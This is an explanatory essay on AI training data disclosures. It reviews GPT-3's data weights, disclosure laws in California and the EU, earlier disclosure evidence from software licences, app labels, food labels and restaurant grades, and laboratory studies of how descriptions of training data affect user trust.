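# Do training data disclosures change what users trust and choose?

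## What a training data disclosure contains and how it could affect a choice

A training data disclosure is a public statement about the data that a developer used to train an AI system. It covers where the data came from, what the developer removed and how much weight each part had in training. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns by predicting the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a very large body of text. That text affects what information the model can give, which languages it handles well and which passages it can repeat word for word.

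California has required training data disclosures from developers of generative AI since 1 January 2026, and the European Union requires a summary from providers of general-purpose models. California's lawmakers defended the requirement largely by arguing that it would help people choose between systems. Lawyers call this approach mandated disclosure, in which the state makes a company give people information so that they can make better decisions for themselves. It works only if someone sees the information, understands it, and then changes what they trust or how they behave.

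### Sources, filtering and weighting

The sources of a training set may include web pages, books, licensed news archives, computer code and users' conversations with a chatbot. Filtering means removing material such as duplicates, toxic text or personal information before training. Weighting means deciding how often to sample each source during training, and a source's weight can be very different from its share of the collected data.

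OpenAI's report on GPT-3, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT, covered all three (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). OpenAI began with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and kept 570 gigabytes. It selected pages by their similarity to collections it already considered good, and removed near-duplicates. It also tried to delete text that overlapped with the tests it would later use to score the model, but reported that a bug had left some in and that retraining would have cost too much. Anyone comparing models by their test scores would want to know about this overlap.

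Their data table has five rows. The third column below, each source's share of the 499 billion tokens collected, follows from the second.

| Source | Tokens | Share of collected tokens | Weight in training | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered) | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 (pages behind shared links) | 19 billion | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
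| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

The last column counts how many times the model went through each source over the whole of training, which ran to 300 billion tokens. The arithmetic is simple:

passes = weight × total training tokens ÷ size of source

For Common Crawl that is 0.60 × 300 ÷ 410, or 0.44, so training left out more than half of the filtered web text. For Wikipedia the printed figures give 0.03 × 300 ÷ 3, or 3.0, and rounding can explain why the table has 3.4. Rounding cannot explain the WebText2 row, where the formula gives about 3.5 but the table has 2.9. Common Crawl was some 137 times the size of Wikipedia, yet a typical Wikipedia sentence appeared in training nearly eight times as often as a typical web sentence. Brown and colleagues deliberately accepted a little overfitting, meaning that the model learns some text too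 exactly, in exchange for better text on average.

A list of source names would leave out all of this. Dolma 3, an openly published training corpus, also contains Common Crawl and Wikipedia, and its Wikipedia portion is about as large as GPT-3's, at 2.7 billion tokens. But *SwaFlow* (2026) reports that the corpus's own weights give Wikipedia only 0.04% of the training mix. At that weight, a training run of two trillion tokens would cover about 30% of the Wikipedia portion, once. Both lists would name Common Crawl and Wikipedia, even though GPT-3's training made eleven times as many passes over Wikipedia.

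Developers now put a good deal of work into choosing weights. *Olmix* (2026) describes a procedure in which they train many small models on different candidate mixes, score each model on a set of tasks, fit a curve that predicts the score from the mix, and solve for the best mix. The resulting table of weights can still leave out how often documents within a source were repeated. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 repeated the better documents within a single source more often than the worse ones, and *Olmo 3* (2025) treats that as a separate decision from the balance between topics.

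Few developers publish this much. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written on the EU's form, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest range on the form. It names one large public dataset, Common Crawl, and mentions filtering for quality, duplicates and safety, but it doesn't give the weight of each source in training. Wikipedia may well be included under "reference materials", but readers can't tell. California's list of twelve topics, which FindLaw (2025) reproduces, covers sources and cleaning but not weights.

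The omission is also common among models that anyone can download. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the documentation of 41 language model releases against 24 criteria. Only three releases gave an adequate breakdown of the kinds of text in the data, all from developers who also shared their training code and data or enough detail to reproduce them. None of the 27 releases with limited access to such material gave one. Meta published the sampling share of each named source for its first Llama model, but its reports on later Llama models had nothing equivalent. The sample leans towards releases with a technical report, so the field is probably less open than these numbers suggest.

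Researchers can estimate some of what a disclosure leaves out by studying the model's vocabulary, which the developer builds from statistics of a text collection. *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026) describes the established version of this method as coarse, because it gives proportions only for whole languages or domains. Checking whether a disclosure is true is harder. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may have learned from a document without ever reproducing it. Outsiders therefore cannot establish from its answers whether the developer described the data truthfully, and most readers have to take the disclosure on trust.

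### Datasheets and model cards

Two document formats from 2018 set the pattern for later disclosures. One is the datasheet, proposed by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018). *Datasheets for Datasets* borrows the idea from electronics, where every capacitor comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. The questions in a datasheet cover seven topics: the dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning and labelling, suitable uses, distribution and maintenance. They are worded to discourage yes-or-no answers. For example, one question asks whether the people in the data consented and, if so, how the collectors requested consent and in what exact wording.

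Gebru and colleagues intended the datasheet for "dataset creators" and "dataset consumers". The consumers are engineers and researchers choosing a dataset to build with, rather than ordinary consumers. Policy makers, consumer advocates and the people whose data is included might also benefit. Gebru and colleagues wanted creators to fill in the datasheet by hand, because answering the questions might lead them to change how they collected the data. They did not offer it as proof of what a dataset contains. Professionals still take the format seriously. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to admit no training dataset to a registry without a datasheet.

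A model card describes the trained model instead. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a document of one or two pages in nine sections, with most of the emphasis on intended uses and on how error rates vary between groups of people. One section covers training data, with the warning that it "may not be possible to provide in practice". For example, one of the paper's two sample cards is for a system that scores online comments for toxicity. Its training data entry begins with the word "proprietary", then gives the source of the comments as forums such as Wikipedia and the New York Times and notes that crowdworkers labelled them.

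Mitchell and colleagues had a wider readership in mind, including machine learning practitioners, software developers, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a system, and individuals whom a model affects. But the comparison they describe, between candidate models for deployment, is a professional's task. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that the cards serve practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. So laws meant to help ordinary people choose rely on formats that specialists designed mostly for other specialists.

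### From publication to a changed choice

For a disclosure to change which system a person uses, five things have to happen in order:

1. The user finds the document.
2. The user reads it.
3. The user understands it.
4. The user learns something that matters to the decision.
5. The user has an acceptable alternative.

Publishing a disclosure does not guarantee that users will see it. *AI, user data and the asymmetry of understanding* (SiliconANGLE, 2026), a trade press article, describes users who discover late that an AI feature has been using their data, although the company had technically disclosed it.

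The fourth step is easy to overlook. A person could understand every line of OpenAI's summary and still not know whether GPT-6 Astra reads Portuguese contracts well. The summary also discloses that OpenAI may train on conversations with ChatGPT, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs, which many people would care about. But a user who minds can change the setting and keep using ChatGPT, in which case the disclosure has affected their behaviour but not their choice of product.

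A person who dislikes one chatbot's data practices may find that other chatbots have much the same ones. Running a model on one's own computer keeps conversations private, but S&P Global (2026) notes that many consumers lack the technical skill to do this.

Some users drop out at each step, and these losses compound. Suppose, with rates invented for illustration, that 5% of users open and read the disclosure. Half of those understand it, half of that group learn something that matters to them, and half of the remainder have an alternative they would accept. Then 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.6% of users, choose differently. Out of a million users, 50,000 read the disclosure and 6,250 choose differently.

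At these rates, a document clear enough for every reader to understand would only double the result, to 1.25%. No improvement in the text could raise it above 5% unless more people opened it. The real rates would have to be measured, and they may not be independent. People who look for a disclosure probably care more than average about its contents, which would raise the later rates. A loss of 6,250 users might be enough to worry a developer, depending on who the customers are and what they pay.

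A disclosure may change how much users trust a system without changing which system they use, and more trust is not always better. Trust here means readiness to rely on what a system produces, and it is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's reliability. If disclosures made people trust both a dependable medical chatbot and a poor one more, users of the poor one would be worse off. If they made people trust the poor one less, average trust might fall even though people's trust had become better calibrated. A survey that finds higher trust after a disclosure therefore doesn't show whether anyone is better informed.

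A stated choice is what people say they would buy, use or avoid, while a revealed choice is what someone observes them doing. Someone can tell a survey that they would never use a chatbot trained on pirated books, yet keep their subscription to one. Respondents give up nothing by stating a choice, so stated choices are weaker evidence about behaviour than revealed ones, though they are far easier to collect.

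### Indirect routes and different audiences

A disclosure can also affect people who never open it, partly through the journalists, researchers, auditors and buyers' advisers who read it on their behalf. For example, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an academic scorecard, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was about 41, and training data was among the most opaque subjects. A buyer can read a score in seconds, but it measures how much a company publishes, so a company could do well by thoroughly documenting poor data.

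Disclosure could also affect a choice indirectly, by changing what the producer does. A company that knows it must describe its data may clean the data up first, and Gebru and colleagues hoped for something like this. The index offers evidence of a weaker effect, on how much companies publish. In 2024 its researchers asked companies to submit reports, and every company they had also scored the year before made new information public, on an average of 16.6 indicators. The average score rose from 37 to 58, then fell in 2025. Part of that fall may have come from changes to the index, since the researchers replaced more than half of the indicators and made others stricter, but some companies did stop disclosing things they had disclosed before. None of this shows that a company changed what it trained on. Shen and colleagues identify three gaps in current policy, one of which is between disclosing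 information and actually changing developers' practices or public understanding.

Consumers mostly want to know whether a system is reliable and what happens to their own data, and few have the time or training to work that out from a list of datasets. Professional buyers, such as a hospital or a bank, can assign staff to read the disclosure and ask for more information before they sign. Wan and colleagues found that the four companies selling mainly to businesses were considerably more open than the rest. This fits the idea that business customers ask for documentation, although four is a small sample and the companies' scores could have other causes. One company that declined to take part said, however, that this kind of transparency does not suit enterprise-focused firms.

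Datasheets were written for developers who build on someone else's model or dataset, and these readers can use technical detail such as weights and filtering rules directly. Rights holders include authors, publishers and people whose personal data ended up in a training set, and they may have no interest in using the system. *Informing data subjects* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, ties the duty to inform people to their ability to object, request access or correct what a company holds. A novelist wants to know whether a particular book is in the data, which a description by category can't show. That would take what Shen and colleagues call membership access, a service that accepts a document and returns yes or no.

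## Earlier disclosure laws: privacy notices, calorie labels and restaurant grades

US lenders have had to state the cost of a loan in a standard way since 1968, and packaged food, phone apps and many restaurants now carry disclosures too. Researchers have measured how several of these disclosures affected what people bought. Training data disclosures are too new for there to be much evidence of their effects, so the older cases are a useful guide. Lawmakers also compare AI disclosures to nutrition labels.

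### The argument that disclosure fails as a method

The best-known critics of mandated disclosure are the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar of Chicago and Carl Schneider of Michigan. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) summarises their book, which they open by suggesting that disclosure may be "the most common and least successful regulatory technique in American law". They object to the technique itself and think decades of redrafting and simplifying disclosures have achieved little.

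Part of the trouble is that a single document often holds more than a reader can take in, and cutting it is hard. A doctor listing the possible side effects of aspirin could name more than twenty, from heartburn to a life-threatening allergic reaction. Leaving some out risks omitting the one that matters to a particular patient. Simpler wording doesn't solve the problem, because explaining a technical term in everyday language takes more words.

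The sheer number of disclosures is a separate problem, which would remain even if every document were excellent. After the financial crisis, a US federal agency redesigned the disclosures for home loans, and the new forms did well when tested on people. But the agency's form is only one of at least 50 that a borrower receives at a mortgage closing, which together easily run to more than a hundred pages. Ben-Shahar compares people's attention to a common pasture, because each lawmaker adds a disclosure to solve one problem without having to account for the attention it takes away from the rest.

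Readers also need skill to use a disclosure. The two critics cite a numeracy test that asked how many heads to expect in 1,000 coin flips, what 1% of 1,000 is, and how to write 1 in 1,000 as a percentage. Among women of above-average literacy, 16% got all three right. Experts cope with complex choices by recognising patterns they have seen many times, and a form can't give that experience to someone making the choice for the first time.

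People can also want information without wanting to use it. In one study the critics cite, patients scored 80 out of 100 for wanting to be informed about their treatment, but only 33 for wanting to make the decision themselves. So if most people in a survey say they would like to know what a chatbot was trained on, that is weak evidence that they would act on the answer.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider conclude that lawmakers should give up on disclosure and ask which problems need other kinds of regulation. A response in The Regulatory Review argues that they overreach by ignoring many situations in which disclosure seems to work. Bubb, a law professor at New York University, takes their criticisms seriously but rejects a general presumption against disclosure. His review, *Tmi?*, calls for rigorous testing of which disclosures work. Researchers have run such tests on software licences, app labels,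 food labels and restaurant grades.

### Software licences and the informed minority

Disclosure might work even if hardly anyone reads it. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde explain why in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* (1979). If some buyers read the contract and walk away from bad terms, and the seller can't tell them from the rest, it has to offer everyone the same contract. Good terms may then cost the seller less than losing those sales, in which case the buyers who read protect the others. Economists and lawyers call this the informed-minority argument, and they have often used it to argue against regulating contract terms directly.

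A simplified calculation shows how large the minority must be. Say a seller earns a margin *m* on each sale, a fairer term costs it *c* per customer, and a share *s* of customers will leave without that term. Offering the term pays only if

*s* × *m* > *c*

In one of Schwartz and Wilde's numerical examples, a third of buyers are informed. If the seller's margin is $64 per customer, those buyers could make the seller accept a term costing up to about $21 per customer. If only 0.2% of buyers read the terms, the seller would accept a term costing at most 13 cents per customer.

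The actual share appears to be about that small. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, followed the web browsing of 45,091 US households for a month in 2007, using a panel that recorded every page they opened and for how long. They looked at visits to 66 companies that sold or gave away software online and posted the licence where shoppers could read it but did not have to. Shoppers opened the licence in 55 of the 120,545 visits to paid-software sites that included at least two page views, or about 0.05%. On free-software sites the rate was 0.14%. Stricter definitions of a shopper, such as someone who had begun to pay, never raised the share much above 0.2%.

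Opening a licence also doesn't mean reading it. The median time on the page was 29 seconds, enough to read perhaps 145 words at an ordinary speed, while the average licence had 2,277 words. The software firm PC Pitstop once hid a promise of $1,000 in its licence for anyone who got in touch. The first person did so after four months and some 3,000 downloads.

Bakos and colleagues then estimated that offering one buyer-friendly term, maintenance and support, would cost a seller more than losing every informed shopper. They think this would probably still hold if the informed share were ten or even a hundred times larger. The few people who did open licences were likelier to check small companies and free software, which was fairly sensible because the risk of a nasty surprise is presumably higher there. The study makes it very unlikely that careful readers are the reason companies offer decent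 terms. It does not show that licences are unfair, because a company may offer decent terms to protect its reputation.

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014), the published version of the study, covered 90 companies and again found that one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence. Opening it takes a click, so the obstacle seems to be the effort of reading and understanding it. *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012) used similar browsing data from 81 software retailers and found that making the licence more prominent had almost no effect on how many people read it. Those who did read it were just as likely to buy when the terms were one-sided.

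This is probably the closest of the older cases to training data disclosures. Like these licences, a summary on a developer's website is a technical document that customers can reach with a click but don't have to open. If chatbot users behaved like software shoppers, a service with a million new customers would get one or two thousand readers, most of whom would leave within a minute. The illustrative 5% readership used earlier would then be far too high. But training data might interest people more than warranty clauses do, and a developer may care about more than direct sales.

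### App privacy labels

Apple tried to make privacy disclosures easier to read by using a short standard label. Since December 2020, it has required app developers to fill in this label, which appears on the app's page in the App Store. The label sorts the data an app collects into three groups: data used to track the user across other companies' apps and sites, data linked to the user's identity, and data not linked to it. Shoppers can use the labels to compare apps just before they download.

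Developers fill in the labels themselves, and many get them wrong. *Lalaine* (2022) compared the labels of 5,102 iPhone apps with the apps' code and behaviour. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) reports that 67% of those labels were inconsistent with what the app did, usually because the developer had not disclosed all the data the app collected or all the purposes. *Goodbye Tracking?* (2022) examined apps labelled as collecting no data and found that 80.2% contained at least one software component made for tracking. An app might not use such a component, but 68.6% of the apps contacted a known tracking company when first opened.

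Some of this is probably honest error. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* describes interviews with 12 app developers, whose common mistakes included misunderstanding Apple's categories and underestimating what third-party components collected. An AI developer who trains on a dataset someone else compiled could easily make the same kind of mistake.

*Data Safety vs. App Privacy* also reports interviews with 12 iPhone users and 12 Android users about the labels on their own type of phone. Most participants missed important information because they did not expand the collapsed sections of Google's version. The researchers had asked them to look at a label, so ordinary shoppers presumably notice less.

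Even so, the labels seem to have changed what people downloaded. Bian, Ma and Tang (2023), in *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy*, studied the 10,000 most downloaded apps of 2020. Most apps exist in an iPhone version and a nearly identical Android version, and at that time only the iPhone version had a label. This allowed them to compare two changes:

effect = change in iPhone downloads − change in Android downloads

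Comparing the iPhone and Android versions of the same app removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally, such as a bad review or a seasonal lull. After a privacy label appeared, weekly downloads of the iPhone version fell by 14% relative to the Android version, and revenue fell by 15%. The drop was 2.2 times as large for apps that tracked users as for apps that did not. The quarter of apps that collected the least data had no statistically significant fall.

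This evidence comes from people's actual choices, and the pattern is roughly what one would expect if they were responding to the labels' contents. Popular and established apps lost less, which Bian and colleagues attribute to a lack of close substitutes. The reaction was also weaker in countries with stronger privacy law, where people may have felt that the law already protected them.

The 14% figure is less certain than the pattern because the comparison assumes that nothing else changed only on iPhones. In April 2021, Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people. This made it harder to target advertisements, including those developers use to win new downloads, so it could have reduced iPhone downloads even if nobody had looked at a label.

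*Impact of App Privacy Label Disclosure on Demand* (Garg and Telang, 2022) found a much smaller effect. It tracked the top 100 apps in each App Store category for the month before and the month after each app's label appeared. Each type of label lowered a free app's rank by about 0.5%, which is a fifth of a place for an app ranked 40th. Paid apps showed no significant effect. These results are preliminary, and they may conflict less with those of Bian and colleagues than they seem to. Rankings are relative, so if every app in a category lost a tenth of its downloads at once, no ranks would change. The top 100 are also popular apps, which stood to lose fewer downloads. Garg and Telang also found that developers timed their labels strategically, which complicates any before-and-after comparison.

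These studies show that a short label at the point of download can probably affect demand. But the labels were often wrong, so people's trust changed without becoming better calibrated, and their choices may not have improved. A developer who honestly declares tracking loses downloads, while one who tracks users and declares nothing may gain them. *Lalaine* warns that false labels can lead people who care about privacy to download the apps they want to avoid.

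### Calorie and nutrition labels

The evidence is strongest for food labels, and includes randomised trials. *Calorie (energy) labelling for changing selection and consumption of food or alcohol* (Clarke and colleagues), a January 2025 review from the medical research network Cochrane, covered 25 studies, most of them in real restaurants, canteens and shops. When menus or shelves showed calories, people selected meals with about 1.8% less energy, or 11 kilocalories less in a 600-kilocalorie meal. The reviewers were fairly confident that the effect was real, and argued that even small daily reductions could add up across a population.

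England's national calorie-labelling law had more discouraging results. Since April 2022, restaurants, cafes and takeaways with at least 250 employees have had to show calories. Polden and colleagues (2024) surveyed 6,578 customers as they left 330 outlets, half of them in the months before the law took effect and the rest a year later. The share who noticed calorie information roughly doubled, but only to around a third. Customers also became better at estimating the energy in their meals. The energy they bought did not fall. The estimated change was a rise of 11 kilocalories, with a 95% confidence interval from 27 fewer to 50 more.

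The English survey can't rule out the small reduction in the Cochrane review, which falls within that interval, but it does make a large effect unlikely, at least in the first year. Customers in England got through only the first few steps from publication to choice. More of them saw the calorie number and more had a realistic idea of what they were eating, yet they ordered much the same food.

The evidence that labels affect purchases is better where similar products differ sharply on one number. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000), the economist Alan Mathios studied salad dressing sales in US supermarkets before and after nutrition labels became compulsory. Makers of low-fat dressings already advertised them as low-fat, but many fattier brands didn't list their fat content, so shoppers couldn't tell which were the fattiest. Once every bottle listed its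 fat content, sales of the fattiest dressings fell. Tastes were already turning against fat, which may explain some of the decline.

Labels can also change the food itself. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan et al., 2019) combined 60 studies. Labelling reduced consumers' energy intake by 6.6% and their fat intake by 10.6%. These effects are larger than Cochrane's and come from a wider mix of label types and study designs. Producers also cut artificial trans fat, which raises the risk of heart disease, by 64%, and sodium by about 9%.

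The trans fat result is by far the largest of these, and shoppers benefited whether or not they read the labels. But it rests on only a few studies, and labelling was not the only pressure on producers. Some cities were banning trans fat from restaurants, newspapers were reporting on its dangers, and producers had workable substitutes. Shangguan's team found no significant change in products' total calories, saturated fat or fibre.

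Nutrition labels can also be inaccurate, and Shen and colleagues report that US agencies do little to check them. When the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples in 1994, it found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels. Federal law allows competitors, but not consumers, to sue. The juice maker POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over Coca-Cola's pomegranate claims while another agency was investigating POM's own claims about preventing disease.

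Producers can also comply in ways that defeat the purpose of a disclosure law. When US law made sesame an allergen that labels must declare, companies began listing it on more foods, because they were less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. This left people with a sesame allergy fewer foods they could safely buy. Shen and colleagues expect something similar from AI developers, who could list thousands of sources without indicating which ones mattered.

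### Restaurant hygiene grades

For years, the hygiene grades displayed in restaurant windows were the favourite example of successful disclosure. Los Angeles County introduced them in January 1998, with an A for an inspection score of 90 or more, a B for the 80s and a C for the 70s. Inspectors had visited restaurants before then, but diners had rarely seen the results.

Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie studied the effects of restaurant grade cards in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). Inspection scores rose after the cards appeared, and customers began to respond to the scores. Revenue rose by about 6% at restaurants with an A and by less than 1% at those with a B, and fell by about 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. Diners moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole drop, so Jin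 and Leslie inferred that restaurants had become cleaner.

In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the health result using more hospital data and separate records of illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California shortly before grading began. An outbreak like that raises the starting point for the comparison. To use hypothetical figures, if admissions normally run at 100 a month and an outbreak pushes them to 125, the return to normal is a 20% fall even if grading has no effect. They also ran the same analysis on other southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading, and found the same apparent benefit.

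So little evidence remains that grades prevented illness. The reanalysis examined illness and did not overturn the finding that customers responded to the grades. Higher inspection scores are harder to interpret, since they could mean cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors. Ho's earlier article, *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), examined more than 700,000 inspections in ten places and gives some reason to doubt the grades themselves. In San Diego nearly every restaurant had an A, so the grades did little to help diners choose. In New York a restaurant's grade did not reliably predict its next inspection result, and disputes over grades drew inspectors away from more serious hazards.

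### Effects through producers and intermediaries

In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil gave a more hopeful account of disclosure, based on 18 US and international policies. They agreed that many disclosures fail, but argued that the successful ones fit into what people already do. A diner choosing where to eat already looks at the front of the restaurant, so reading a grade posted there takes no extra effort. The company must then notice customers' reactions and respond as the law intended. A policy can fail at either point, for example if customers react but the company finds it cheaper to improve the label than the product.

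They cited Los Angeles restaurant grades as one of their leading examples of success, but they wrote before the reanalysis. Losing the health result weakens their evidence more than their reasoning, because diners did use the grades. Software licences, which interrupt a purchase and are hard to compare, failed just as their account would predict.

*Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014) reviewed the psychological research and concluded that, in many cases, disclosure barely affects the people who receive the information but does change the behavior of those who provide it. One reason is that companies overestimate how closely the public will read a disclosure, so they improve their practices in advance. The review calls this the telltale heart effect, after the Edgar Allan Poe story in which a murderer imagines that others can hear his victim's heart beating. If the effect is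 real, a document with almost no readers could still do some good, at least until companies learned how few people read it.

Producers can also react to disclosure in harmful ways. Advisers who have disclosed a conflict of interest sometimes give more biased advice, because they feel they have given fair warning. *Is More Information Better?* (David Dranove and colleagues, 2003) examines the effects of publishing death rates for heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania. Surgeons and hospitals became less willing to operate on very ill patients, who would have worsened their figures, and those patients did worse as a result.

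Some disclosure laws aim to help people choose among the products on sale, while others aim to push sellers to improve their products. Craswell, a law professor at Stanford, argues that counting readers is a fair test of the first kind but can badly underrate the second. Judged by the second aim, trans fat labelling could count as a success even if shoppers had ignored it. California's lawmakers mostly had the first aim in mind, so readership and users' choices are reasonable tests of their training data law.

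Intermediaries such as journalists and researchers can also make a disclosure useful when few consumers read it. Unlike an informed minority of shoppers, they don't need to be numerous or to buy anything. Shen and colleagues argue that training data laws should be written mainly for these intermediaries, since a full account of sourcing and processing would overwhelm an ordinary consumer.

Ben-Shahar argues that reliable intermediaries mostly replace mandated disclosure and do not need it for their work. That is plausible for toasters, which a consumer magazine can buy and test, but less so when only the company has the information. Since 1975 US banks have had to report where they make home loans, and Fung and colleagues count this among the policies that worked. Few borrowers looked at the figures, but community groups used them to show which neighbourhoods banks were avoiding, which they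 could not have learned by visiting a branch. A second law let those groups challenge bank mergers on that basis.

Training data is more like the loan records than the toaster, because outsiders can rarely work out what it contains from a chatbot's answers. A disclosure mandate is therefore more useful to intermediaries here than Ben-Shahar allows. They would still need disclosures detailed enough to analyse and an audience that cared about the results.

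### Conditions under which disclosure worked

People responded most clearly when they could see the information as they chose. Diners saw the grade at the door and app users saw the label beside the download button, whereas software shoppers had to look for a licence. Placement alone was not enough, since two thirds of customers in England did not notice calorie counts even though they were printed on the menu.

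A measure that people already cared about and could compare at a glance also helped. People need no expertise to compare the grams of fat in two bottles of dressing, or an A grade with a B. A description of data sources has no such scale. It is not obvious whether a chatbot trained on more news articles and fewer web forums is better, and the answer may depend on what the user wants to do with it.

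People also needed alternatives if they were to act on a disclosure. Apps with close substitutes lost more downloads than dominant ones, and a diner put off by a C grade could eat at another restaurant nearby. Chatbot users may have less choice because, as Shen and colleagues point out, most developers train on as much of the internet as they can collect.

Producers made the biggest changes when they could easily improve the figure they had to publish. Food companies could replace trans fat without customers noticing much difference, but cutting calories usually means a smaller or less appealing product, and on average companies did not cut them. Similarly, an AI developer can drop one contested dataset more easily than it can retrain a large model on licensed material alone.

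Finally, someone outside the company has to check disclosures. Hygiene grades came from inspectors who visited the kitchens, though the inspectors had their own failings. Developers wrote their own app labels, and two thirds of the labels examined were wrong. When nobody checks, a disclosure that people act on can do more harm than one they ignore, because customers go to whichever company describes itself most favourably.

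## Experiments that told users about an AI system's training data

The studies of labels and grades tracked people buying real products, but researchers have mostly studied training data descriptions in the laboratory. They describe the data behind an imaginary AI system to volunteers, then ask how much the volunteers would trust it. Two groups, one at the University of Manitoba and one at Penn State, have run many of these experiments.

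### Four imaginary systems

In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) adapted the datasheet, a format for engineers, so that ordinary users could read it. Their version covered five topics: how the data was gathered, the demographics of the people in it, recommended uses, potential issues, and general information. Clicking a topic opened questions with short answers.

Anik and Bunt first showed a draft of their training data disclosure to 17 people, recruited through campus posters and personal contacts, and interviewed them about it. Sixteen thought information about training data could affect their trust in a system. More than half did not know that machine learning systems could be unfair, and one reasoned that a computer program should be fair because computers are accurate. Participants understood the entries on who had created, funded and maintained the dataset but rated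 them low on usefulness, so Anik and Bunt dropped all three.

Another 27 people took part in the main study. Nine had some training in machine learning, eight had a computing or engineering background but no machine learning training, and ten had neither. Each read about four systems: one that recommended bail decisions, one that read facial expressions, one that recommended university admissions and one that identified people by voice. The descriptions of the bail and facial expression systems contained red flags, such as small samples, a lopsided mix of race and gender, and past problems with the data. The data for the other two looked fairly balanced. Participants answered a questionnaire after each description and gave a long interview at the end.

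The table shows the median scores. Some measures add up the answers to several questions, so the last column gives each gap in points per question, on a seven-point scale.

| Measure (range) | Balanced data | Red flags | Gap per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system (6–42) | 31.0 | 26.5 | 0.75 |
| Fairness of the system (4–28) | 22.5 | 17.5 | 1.25 |
| Fairness of the training (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
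| Comfort with the system (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

All four gaps were statistically significant, and judgements of the system's fairness changed more than trust did. Participants trusted the systems with flawed data less, but their median trust score was still slightly above 24, the neutral point of the scale.

The same two systems always had the red flags, which weakens the comparison. Some people may dislike the idea of software recommending bail, whatever data it was trained on, and the scores can't separate that dislike from a reaction to the description. Giving half of the participants a bail system with balanced data would have separated the two.

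In the interviews, all 27 participants said the descriptions had affected their trust, and 22 said the contents were the reason. One of the 22 said that "just being honest about your specs, doesn't mean that they're necessarily good specs". Another had assumed that a clever algorithm processed the data, and lost confidence on learning that paid online workers had done it. But five participants said that the mere presence of a description raised their trust by showing that the organisation was trying to be open, and a company could earn that kind of trust with almost any document.

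Two thirds of the participants found the demographics most influential. One imagined being a rejected applicant from India and checking what share of the data came from Indian students. This check is useful for a system that judges people, because the system may judge a group badly if its data leaves that group out. A list like GPT-3's, which includes web pages, books and Wikipedia, is harder for users to relate to themselves.

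Some participants looked at the size of the dataset first. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to ordinary users, also describes people who took a large dataset as a sign of accuracy. One of them liked the idea of "a big pool of data to pull from". Size would do little to help anyone choose between leading chatbots, since all of them are trained on enormous collections of text, but it might reassure people about all of them.

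Four of the nine participants with machine learning training thought the descriptions would be more useful to people with such training. None of the other participants shared this concern, and only one, whose first language was not English, reported any difficulty. These results are encouraging, but participants were judging their own understanding, which Anik and Bunt did not test.

Anik's project page, *Does Transparency About Training Data Change How Users Trust AI?*, describes the result as "calibrated, not inflated, trust". Trust did move in the sensible direction, but the systems were imaginary, so there were no real error rates to compare it with. The study shows that people's trust follows a description when they read it closely. Whether this brings their trust closer to a system's actual reliability depends on how truthful the description is and how well it predicts performance.

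The study also lacked a control group that saw no description, so it can't show whether disclosure raises or lowers trust compared with no disclosure. Two participants said they would have found the systems more reliable, or felt more confident in them, without the descriptions. If many people assume that AI systems are trained on good data until they learn otherwise, honest disclosure could reduce trust overall, which might be an improvement.

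### How much detail to show, and when

In a 2024 study, Anik and Bunt gave 39 people information about the training data of an automated hiring system and asked them to criticise the system. Some read the information as a continuous story, while others chose which questions to open and read the answers. In *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?*, Anik reports that those who read the story connected several problems and thought about the system as a whole. Those who used the question format made more specific criticisms and felt more in control, but they looked only into what they already suspected, so they missed other problems.

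Most people who consult a disclosure on a developer's website will probably use it in this second way, because they come with a particular concern. Someone worried about privacy may read the entry on personal data and skip the one on languages.

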